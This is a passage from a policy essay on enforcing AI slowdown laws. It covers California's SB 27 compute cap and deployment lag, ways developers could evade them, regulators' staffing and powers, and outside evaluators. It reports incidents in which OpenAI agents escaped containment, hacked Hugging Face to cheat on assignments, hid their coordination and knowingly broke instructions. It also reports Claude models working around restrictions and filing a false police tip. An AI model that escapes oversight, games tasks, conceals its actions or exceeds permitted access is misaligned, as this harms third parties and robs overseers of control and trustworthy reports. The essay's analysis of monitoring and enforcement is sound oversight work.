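The pretraining delay slows progress much less. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Amodei could still be right that the delay hurts a company, since the company can lose ground to its rivals without slowing the technology much. Six weeks spent securing the weights may also be worthwhile, even if the delay hardly slows AI development.

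Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if disaster were six model generations away and all progress stopped during every wait, the waits would delay it by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. On Lifland's modelling, the delay would be shorter. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally. Someone who accepts that premise will want a halt, but someone who thinks the danger is manageable has a reason to put the wait into law, since a law would bind the competitors too.

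### What SB 27 would require

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would do so and add a cap on research compute. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring it.

The AI Futures Project published a detailed reading two days later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, strongly support the bill, and disclose that they advised the Secure AI Project on it. They describe these terms:

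| Part of the bill | Terms |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | A "very large frontier developer", which has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Research compute cap | A maximum percentage of the developer's computing power for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents; the percentage is blank |
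| Deployment lag (the waiting period) | No use of a frontier model to automate frontier AI research for a set time after its weights "were last changed"; the length is blank |
| What the lag allows | Training the model, evaluating it, serving it to customers, and safety and security work |
| Start | 1 April 2027 for the cap and the lag |
| Further state powers | From July 2027 the California Office of Emergency Services can limit the rate of progress in other ways, or set a minimum amount of computing for safety |
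| Penalties | Court orders, and fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day; that percentage is also blank |

The blanks leave open how strict the bill would be. A cap of 90% might not affect anyone, while a cap of 10% would force most developers to reorganise. The numbers could also change soon after they are filled in, because the Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the wait every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies could lobby the office at each review. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the bill restrains the office somewhat by requiring it to make findings and consider less burdensome options before it imposes a limit.

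Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. It could apply to fewer, because only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A developer that moved enough of its experiments to smaller models would escape both limits, and researchers already often test ideas on small models.

The April start date is ambitious. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January, less than three months earlier. California bills normally take effect the following January, and an earlier start requires an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote in each house. Yet even April may be too late, judging by forecasts from Lifland and colleagues. One of them has a median forecast of May 2027 for AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and the others expect it later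 that year.

Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would preempt for three years any state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it. Amodei argues that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further.

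In *RTFB*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists supporters of SB 27 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though one commentator, Roon, dislikes the idea of capping a fraction of computing power. Mowshowitz endorses the bill. He would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively, but he accepts that risk now because recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

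### What counts as frontier AI research

SB 27 depends on sorting a company's work into categories. Its monthly reports would show how the company splits its computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Some work is easy to classify, such as training the next flagship model (research and development) or answering a customer's tax question (serving customers).

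Work on making models cheaper to run is harder to classify. It helps customers, but it also makes research cheaper, because in modern training a model attempts millions of tasks and learns from the results. A method that halves the cost of answering customers may also halve the cost of those attempts. Fine-tuning a model for a bank is similarly hard to classify, because it looks like work for a customer until the developer uses what it learned to improve its main model.

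A drafter could classify work by its intended purpose, but the company can describe that purpose as it likes. Classifying by result would be more objective, but nobody knows the result until the work is done. The least bad rule may be to presume that any training or experiment on a frontier model is research unless the developer can show that it served one named customer and that nothing from it went into a later model. This would be too broad in some cases, but a mistake would use up part of the company's allowance rather than send anyone to prison.

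Safety research raises the same problem more acutely. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and became a standard way of making chatbots useful. A technique that keeps an agent following its instructions makes it both safer and a better research assistant. The staff also overlap. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people, including some of its most senior capability leads, to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved.

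Under SB 27, a company that called a project safety work would no longer have to count it towards the research cap, and could count it towards any safety minimum that the Office of Emergency Services set. Removing the safety exemption would be worse, because it would stop a developer from using its best model to find flaws in that same model. A drafter could keep the exemption but restrict how developers use the results. A developer could then use a model in its waiting period to find a safety technique, but could not apply the technique to a more capable model until the wait ended, unless the technique was urgently needed and an evaluator approved an exception.

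Lifland and colleagues warn that the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Chips can do more operations per second if they handle each number less precisely. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research and half for customers. If the customer chips run in a less precise mode that performs four times as many operations, the company could report that research makes up only 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20% of the total, even though research still uses half the chips. Counting chip-hours, weighted by what each type of chip costs to rent, would be harder to manipulate.

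### When the wait begins and what it covers

SB 27 counts the waiting period from when a model's weights were "last changed". This wording is more precise than Amodei's "significantly greater capabilities", and it covers even small upgrades. Read literally, though, it would require a developer that corrects a small fault on day 70 to start the wait again, which would discourage corrections.

A developer can avoid restarting the wait by saving a copy of the weights each day and leaving it unchanged. If each copy counts as a separate model and the wait is 75 days, the developer can always use the version from 75 days ago while it keeps training the latest one. This seems reasonable, because it keeps the models used for automated research a fixed time behind the frontier. If all the copies count as one model, a developer that trains continuously can never use any of them. The law should specify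 whether each copy counts as a separate model.

A better scaffold can turn a mediocre research agent into a good one without altering the model's weights, and a model that had already completed its wait could use the scaffold at once. Restarting the wait for every new scaffold would be too broad, because programmers change scaffolds daily. Engineers can also attach a small set of extra weights and leave the originals untouched. A sensible definition would count the extra weights as a change, since otherwise almost any fine-tuning could avoid the wait.

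The law also leaves a gap around code that the model writes during the lag. In that period, the developer also may not use the model's output to "materially improve" frontier architectures or training processes, which clearly covers a faster training algorithm. It's less clear whether the ban covers a repair to the program that schedules jobs in the data centre, although the repair might let researchers run 5% more experiments. A court would have to decide whether 5% is material.

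A bigger problem is that a developer could store up a model's research during the wait. The developer is allowed to evaluate the model while it waits, and a realistic test of research ability is to give it real research problems. By the end of a 75-day wait, the developer could have thousands of solutions. If the restriction on the model's output ends with the wait, the developer can use them all on day 76 and recover much of the lost time. A drafter could prevent this by requiring tests to use problems the developer has already solved, or by starting a separate wait for each piece of output on the day the model produces it.

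### Smaller models, partners and other countries

Lifland and colleagues object mainly that neither limit covers models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. They think methods are probably improving so fast that a new model below that threshold could outperform the larger, older models that a lag of several months would still allow.

The estimates in the previous section suggest that this depends on the length of the lag. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a developer could match GPT-5 with 10²⁵ FLOP after about ten months. At MIRI's highest estimate, a 60-fold fall, it would take five and a half months. A newer model that took more computation would take longer to match. So a 75-day lag might survive ordinary progress, unless AI has already sped up progress beyond these estimates.

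Distillation is a quicker way to avoid the lag. A developer could distil a waiting model into a copy that took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, then use the copy for research immediately. The developer could argue that it had not improved any frontier training process, because the copy is too small to be a frontier model. The law could close this gap by applying the lag to every model that a developer deliberately trains on a waiting model's output, whatever its size. Removing the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend, would be the simplest way to fix both problems. The $1 billion test would still protect small companies.

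A developer could also move the research to a partner. The lag still lets the developer serve customers, so it could sell a start-up access to its new model on the first day. The start-up could then do the forbidden research without a lag and without using any of the developer's allowance. The developer could get the results back by licensing them, buying the start-up or hiring its staff. The ban on using the model's output would apply in principle, but an investigator would have to trace an idea through two companies. A drafter could count any research that a developer pays for, or has a right to use, as the developer's own. That would cover contracts and subsidiaries, but not a start-up that published its findings.

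California may not be able to regulate research that a developer moves out of the state. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even pigs raised in other states. But SB 27 regulates research rather than products sold in the state, so a developer doing its research in Texas could argue that the pork ruling doesn't give California authority over it. A federal law would avoid this dispute and could cover an American company's foreign subsidiaries, but it could not limit research by an independent company in China.

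### Illustration: halving the research share

In this hypothetical example, a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research, and its total computing power doubles every ten months. A new law caps the research share at 30%.

| Month | Total computing power | Research at 60% | Research at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | 200 | 120 | 60 |
| 20 | 400 | 240 | 120 |

Research computing falls by half at once. Ten months later it is back at 60, and from then on it grows as fast as before but stays ten months behind where it would have been. Halving the share therefore causes a one-time delay of one doubling time. A fixed cap causes a shorter delay when the industry builds data centres faster.

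A drafter who wants a single delay, perhaps to give inspectors time to start work, could use a fixed percentage cap. A lasting slowdown requires a cap that keeps falling. To hold research computing at 30 units in this example, the cap would have to drop by about 19% every quarter, from 30% to 24%, then to 20%. SB 27's quarterly reviews would allow this, but the Office of Emergency Services would have to tighten the cap repeatedly over the companies' objections. A limit on the absolute amount of research computing would keep it at 30 units without any further decisions.

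Capping research at a share of a developer's computing power also rewards expansion. Under a 30% cap, a developer already at the limit must add seven chips for other work for every three it adds for research. It could put those seven to use by giving away a popular chatbot. A company with a billion users could therefore do far more research than an equally capable rival with few customers. An absolute limit would treat the two companies alike, but it would also remove some of the reward for serving the public.

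### Illustration: adding a 75-day wait

These figures are also invented. A developer produces a new model every 120 days, and each model helps to build the next, so there are 3.0 cycles a year (365 ÷ 120). If work on the next model stopped completely during a 75-day wait, each cycle would take 195 days and there would be 1.9 a year.

In practice, the developer would keep using its older model during the wait. If research with that model runs at a fraction *f* of its speed with the new one, the team completes 75*f* days' worth of work in that time, and the cycle takes 195 − 75*f* days.

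| Speed with the older model | Days per cycle | Cycles per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 195 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 158 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 135 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 120 | 3.0 |

The more AI has already accelerated research, the more a wait can slow it. If AI has doubled the pace, as Cotra's judgement implies for Anthropic, a team that gave up AI would still work at half speed. The older model must be at least as useful as no model, so *f* is at least 50% and a 75-day wait can't reduce the pace below 2.3 cycles a year. If the older model is nearly as good as the new one, the wait hardly changes the pace.

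The lag's effect grows as AI takes over more of the work. If people contribute almost nothing, the older model is far too weak to replace the new one, and a cycle takes only 30 days, then a lag would cut the number of cycles from 12.2 a year to about 3.5. Lifland and colleagues favour combining a cap with a lag because a cap slows research immediately and a lag slows it most once AI does the research by itself.

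For a lasting slowdown, a waiting period has an advantage over a fixed cap because it delays every new generation. But a drafter should expect it to have little effect in the first year, and should let an agency lengthen it when a new model is only slightly better than the one it replaces. The developer could also make each generation a bigger step by using the computing power it can't spend on automated research for a larger training run. SB 27's cap would prevent this because training counts towards it, but a waiting period alone would not.

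## What an enforcer must be able to do

A waiting period slows a developer only if somebody outside the company can tell when the wait began and what the company's agents did during it. Enforcement capacity means the staff, skill, money, access and speed an enforcer needs to detect a breach, prove it and stop it. The enforcer of an AI law must be able to do five things: find out who is training what, gain access, measure whatever the law forbids, decide in time, and ensure that developers obey its orders.

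### Finding out who is training what

An enforcer must know who controls large numbers of AI chips. Chipmakers know their buyers, cloud companies know who rents from them, and electricity suppliers know which sites draw 20 megawatts. The enforcer needs the legal power to demand records from all three, because a developer that meant to break the law would not register itself.

A law based on the size of training runs requires the least investigation. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example took 10,000 chips for 289 days, and the electricity use of a site that large is hard to hide. A law based on capability requires the most investigation because it also covers small models. A distilled model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations would need only 3,000 chips for about a month, and an enforcer couldn't tell it from a harmless project by looking at electricity records.

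The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has tried to keep track of AI chips since the United States restricted sales to China in 2022, with discouraging results. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In one data centre, that many chips could finish the 10²⁶ run in three weeks. BIS had a budget of about $191 million at the time, but only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a common smuggling route.

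Enforcement at home should be easier. Smugglers exploit resellers and shell companies in countries where BIS has few staff, while an American inspector could visit an American data centre and count the chips. But the count wouldn't show what the chips were computing. In the EU, the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, according to an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute use and test results.

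Employees can supply some of the information an enforcer lacks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has launched a whistleblower tool and a complaint tool. If a forbidden project leaves no trace outside the company, an employee who reports it may be the enforcer's only source.

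### Gaining access

Once it has found a developer, the enforcer needs the power to demand documents, run the model, read computer logs and question staff. It also needs people who know what to ask for. A limit on pace requires the most access. An inspector can check a training threshold once per model, from a single total. To check a cap on research compute, the inspector has to know what the developer's chips are doing every day while the cap lasts. To check a waiting period, the inspector has to know which model wrote which piece of code.

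The AI Office has had strong powers on paper since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and fine a company €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The AI Office soon used those powers, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as external evaluation and the monitoring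 of how models are used. In late November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. Despite its legal powers, it was still asking for a count of the incidents four months after OpenAI's breach, perhaps because the companies were slow or because the answers were hard to find.

The AI Office may also lack power over the work a halt would need to stop. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing beyond its reach, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. If the lawyers are right, the EU cannot act against a model that a laboratory is still developing until it is on the market.

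The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has no power to demand access. It is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, and has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies let it test their models "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to its experts. Other agencies have struggled to get access too. The think tank IFP found that the agency responsible for defending American infrastructure against hackers still didn't have Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

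Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also lacks direct regulatory powers, but companies cooperate with it. They have good reason to, since its testers find flaws that the companies can fix. Companies would have much less reason to invite testers whose findings could shut them down, so a halt can't rely on voluntary access.

### What the developers themselves missed

Access may not be enough, because developers with complete access to their own systems have failed to stop their models in time. Axios reports that during a safety exercise OpenAI ran in July, more than a thousand agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their instructions.

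Anthropic has had similar problems. On 9 October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. In one July case, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

An inspector who relies on company reports can't learn of a problem before the company does. Suppose a law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. If discovery takes two months, the inspector may not hear until two months and three days after the incident. The law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents, keep complete logs, and let the inspector search those logs directly.

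Reading a sample of the logs would catch only large incidents. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a week, and an agent escapes in 20 of them. An inspector who reads a random 1% has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing all 20. A breakout involving a thousand sessions would almost certainly appear in the sample, though the inspector would still have to recognise it. To catch small incidents, the enforcer needs software that searches all the logs, and that may be getting harder to build. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

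An enforcer should give outsiders an easy way to report incidents. The owners of a hacked website, for example, may notice the break-in before the AI developer does.

The incidents matter much less for a law based on size. No company would perform 10²⁶ operations unknowingly, because the run costs over $100 million. But a company could break a waiting period by accident if an agent chose the newest model for a research job and no manager checked. It would then lack the knowledge that a criminal conviction might require.

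### Measuring what the law forbids

A size rule requires engineers who can audit a count of operations. A pace rule requires people who can do that and also distinguish research from serving customers. A capability rule requires specialists who can get the best performance out of a model and judge whether it exceeds the legal limit, and even they may not be able to prove in court that it does.

Specialists don't yet have a method for measuring some capabilities. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyses a framework for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. The framework relies on measuring recursive self-improvement and loss of control, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure either. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it would be measuring. Even terms that seem simpler can take years to define. In 2022, Congress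 passed a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

Where methods do exist, governments have few people to apply them. The EU's AI Office has 145 staff, but only 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, if the 2027 budget allows. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety team have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU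 AI Office Actually Have?*).

CAISI is smaller still. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's ratio is closer to a sixth because it also counts a temporary loan. Both ratios imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. That is close to the $84 million IFP estimates CAISI needs to do everything the administration has asked of it. A limited version would cost $26 million.

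The British institute seems to get results for its money. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several recent models list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The documents may understate CAISI's work, because it could have found flaws that nobody outside the government heard about. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

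Salaries limit an enforcer's hiring. IFP's budget assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and costs about $350,000 with overheads. At that cost, $10 million pays for 28 people and no computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have commonly advertised research jobs with salaries above $300,000, plus shares that can be worth far more. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, can pay senior researchers above the ordinary cap, but it would have to do so for many of them.

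Staffing is an obstacle as well as funding. CAISI requires US citizenship and in-person work, which rules out many of the field's researchers, and at the end of September none of its six teams was hiring. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Most people who know how frontier developers work have worked for one. If that experience can get them removed, the government will struggle to find anyone qualified.

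### Deciding in time

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR uses mostly software tasks and measures their length by how long a skilled person would need. It counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if the model succeeds at least half the time.

A federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them before it can issue a final version. If that takes 18 months, the length of the tasks that models can handle would double five times on the same trend (18 ÷ 3.6), making it 2⁵ = 32 times longer. In METR's November report, public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. By the time the rule was final, they would handle tasks of 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

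The trend may not last that long, and a model that can do a task 32 times longer isn't necessarily 32 times as dangerous. But the problem remains even if progress slows a lot. With a doubling time of 7.2 months, the tasks would still become almost six times longer.

The same trend would make an enforcer's tests obsolete. IFP expects most new tests to last many years before they need major updates, so it budgets for fewer engineers later. That seems optimistic for tests of long tasks. If the hardest task in a test takes a person 100 hours, models would reach a 50% success rate on it in about seven months.

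The enforcer also has to keep up with individual models. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each produced three models a year, the enforcer would have 15 to test. At 75 days per model, it would be testing about three at any time (15 × 75 ÷ 365). If each test took a team of 15 people, the enforcer would need about 46 full-time testers, which is more than the AI Office's whole safety team. The team size is a guess, but the calculation shows why a few dozen people can't also write the rules, inspect the data centres and investigate incidents.

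A capability rule requires the most from an enforcer because every new model needs a new judgement. A training threshold needs a new judgement only when somebody revises the number, and a waiting period automatically stops the developer while the enforcer works.

The law therefore has to settle what happens when the enforcer runs late. OpenAI's framework would make a federal evaluation compulsory before release, but the evaluator, CAISI, couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation missed a deadline. Khan observes that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to keep pace. Under a licensing system, developers would have to wait for approval, so an understaffed agency would halt the industry by leaving applications undecided.

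A government can act quickly without waiting for its experts. In June the Commerce Department invoked its export-control powers, and Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to restrict a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the suspension, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

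### Making the order stick

An order to stop a training run is fairly easy to check. The enforcer can send an inspector to the data centre or have the operator cut the power. Stopping customers from using a model is also easy if it runs only on the developer's computers, as Anthropic's suspension showed.

An order to destroy a finished model is much harder to enforce. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The enforcer would need to know about every copy and have the power to search for them, including at cloud companies and partners. Capability bans depend on this knowledge and power more than other rules do, because the developer may finish the model before anyone learns that it is illegal. Under a pace rule, the model is legal and the enforcer only has to stop certain uses of it, though it has to keep checking for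 them.

Fines may not be enough to deter violations. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the AI Act's 3% maximum would be €1.2 billion. A developer that expected to earn more than that by reaching the market first might break the rule and pay. SB 27's daily fines would be harder to absorb, depending on the percentage California sets, which the bill leaves blank.

An enforcer also needs political support, especially against foreign companies. Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The Commission might hesitate to ban an American model if it expected tariffs in return. Even if it banned the model from the European market, it could not stop the developer from training the next one in Texas.

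The United States could do more, since most frontier developers are American, but it can't send inspectors into Chinese data centres. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would rely on international agreements and export controls to restrain developers abroad, and the smuggling estimates suggest that export controls would only slow a determined developer. An agreement could let foreign inspectors in, but each country would need to trust that it could detect cheating by the others. The open letter calls for EU leaders to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Until something like that exists, a national halt binds only the developers within that country's reach.

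### A new agency or a stronger office

Congress could create a new agency, strengthen CAISI, borrow staff from elsewhere or let officials issue emergency rules. These remedies differ most in how soon they would work. The times below are guesses, and the last column applies METR's doubling time to them.

| Remedy | Time until it works | Growth in task length by then |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules | 1 month | 1.2 times |
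| Borrowed staff | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| A larger office in Commerce | 12 months | 10 times |
| A new department | 24 months | About 100 times |

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue for a new expert agency. They compare American technology policy to software patched so often that each new feature is harder to add. In their view, the government has built up "regulatory debt" by applying old laws to technologies they were never meant for. They cite the June export controls as one example. The new agency would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect data, and prepare for future technologies.

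Ramzanali and Lenhart also reject the idea that industry could mostly regulate itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the one American stockbrokers run to police themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that the brokers' body works only because a government agency supervises it and enforces nearly a century of securities law.

The argument for a permanent agency with its own legal powers is convincing, since CAISI's troubles come largely from lacking such powers. Making the agency so broad is harder to justify if the aim is to halt or slow AI. Competition policy usually tries to help more companies challenge the leaders, but a slowdown is easier to enforce with only five companies to watch. Ramzanali and Lenhart could answer that the big technology companies are hard to regulate because of their size and secrecy. Even so, an agency that had to set up all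 these functions at once would probably take longer to get any of them working.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) makes a narrower proposal in *The AI Regulatory Commission*. He suggests a body of perhaps five members, which might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. A group deliberates better than a single head, but it may take longer to order a stop. Sunstein doubts that Congress could make the commission independent of the president.

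Strengthening CAISI would be faster because it already has testers and relationships with the companies. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. According to Transformer, House rules kept the funding at $20 million, the ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

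FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded centre that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Much of the increase over CAISI's present budget would pay for secure computing and specialised staff. None of these sums is large for a federal government trying to prevent a catastrophe.

CAISI's place in government is a bigger problem than its budget. It is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth. That goal can conflict with stopping a profitable product, so some legislators have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War. The administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to two of the president's advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*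 (2026). Supporters told ABC News that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. But losing three senior people could also leave such a small office with less expertise.

Borrowed staff could start soonest. Other agencies can lend employees to CAISI or pay it to do evaluations, and universities can send researchers temporarily. IFP considers these measures piecemeal and insufficient even for a limited centre. Borrowed staff also return to their employers, often just as they have learned the job. They would be most useful in the first months of a new law, especially if they are intelligence and weapons specialists who already have security clearances.

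Emergency rules would let officials act before a permanent rule was finished, though courts limit when an agency can skip the usual procedure. Such rules solve only the problem of speed. Officials would still need expert staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous, and without that staff, emergency powers could easily lead to a repeat of the events of June.

The remedies work better together. Congress could immediately give CAISI the power to demand records and access, staff it partly with borrowed experts, and build a permanent agency around it. It could also start with a size rule, which is the easiest to enforce, and add capability tests as the staff learned to run them.

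### A pause that waits for its enforcer

Sanders and Casar want a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, but their pause would begin before the agency existed. In the meantime, the Justice Department could prosecute violations, but it isn't set up to audit training runs. The large companies would probably still obey, because they couldn't easily hide a run above 10²⁵ operations from their own employees. Smaller experiments, and research by agents on existing models, would go largely unmonitored.

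The opposite objection is that a pause tied to the department's readiness might never end. The history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives this some support. Congress created the bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later. But Republican senators refused to confirm any director unless Congress first changed the bureau's structure, and without a director it couldn't use some of its powers. President Obama appointed one in January 2012 without the Senate's approval. A Senate majority that wanted to keep AI paused could use the same tactic against the new department, and the pause would last as long as the dispute.

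A fixed end date would prevent this, but developers could then wait for the date, and their allies in Congress could withhold the department's money so that it wasn't ready. Congress could instead set an end date that only a new vote could extend. Legislators would then have to defend a longer pause in public, although a divided Congress might let the pause lapse by accident.

The best evidence of readiness would be a trial. The law could require the department to inspect every large data centre in the country before the pause ended, test several existing models and reach a decision on each model within, say, 60 days. An outside auditor could hide a few forbidden training runs and altered models for the department to find. If the department missed most of them, that would give Congress a much better reason to extend the pause than a list of vacant posts would.

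## Evaluators paid by the companies they test

A government that can't hire enough testers can require developers to hire outside evaluators, and most of the 2026 proposals do. These evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities and check developers for dangerous practices. Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that both state and federal lawmakers were promoting the idea by August.

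Private evaluators avoid the salary problem because they can pay market rates and pass the cost on to the companies they test. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Khan doubts that private evaluators are necessary. Governments usually rely on outside assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as with the security of cloud services, but there are only about five frontier developers. There is also no real pool of people qualified to audit them, so the government would have to help create a private auditing industry. Khan concedes that the work could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally. Government testers would be easier to keep independent, but the government would have to be able to hire them.

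### Who approves, chooses and pays

A law that relies on private evaluators has to specify who approves them, who picks one for each developer, and who pays them. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the Illinois law with the June draft of the Great American AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own frameworks the same month.

| Text | Who approves evaluators | Who chooses | Who pays |
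|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Nobody, but they need "demonstrated competence" | The developer | The developer |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | CAISI, by licence | The developer | CAISI would write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding |
| OpenAI's framework | CAISI, by certification | The developer | The developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Possibly a licensing system | The developer, or random assignment in high-stakes cases | Possibly the government or a common industry fund |

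Licensing evaluators is useful only if they can be refused a licence or lose it. Under the June draft, CAISI would set minimum requirements for audits and could revoke licences. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, also sets standards for evaluators. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let evaluators certify themselves, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026).

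The law also has to define the evaluator's job. Under OpenAI's framework, Khan notes, the yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass by following it. The June draft would have evaluators twice a year judge the plan itself as well as the developer's compliance with it, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*.

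Supporters and critics of the draft disagree about what would happen after a bad evaluation. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* praises the draft because an attorney general could go to court if an evaluator found a product too dangerous to release. Bullock thinks the enforcement powers are unclear. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but a developer that did both might not have to act on the auditor's findings.

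### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind July's Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in the company's procedures, such as unmonitored internal agents. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it is an evaluator that wants to do embedded work, but OpenAI's agents did escape during an internal exercise, before any test of a finished model would have taken place.

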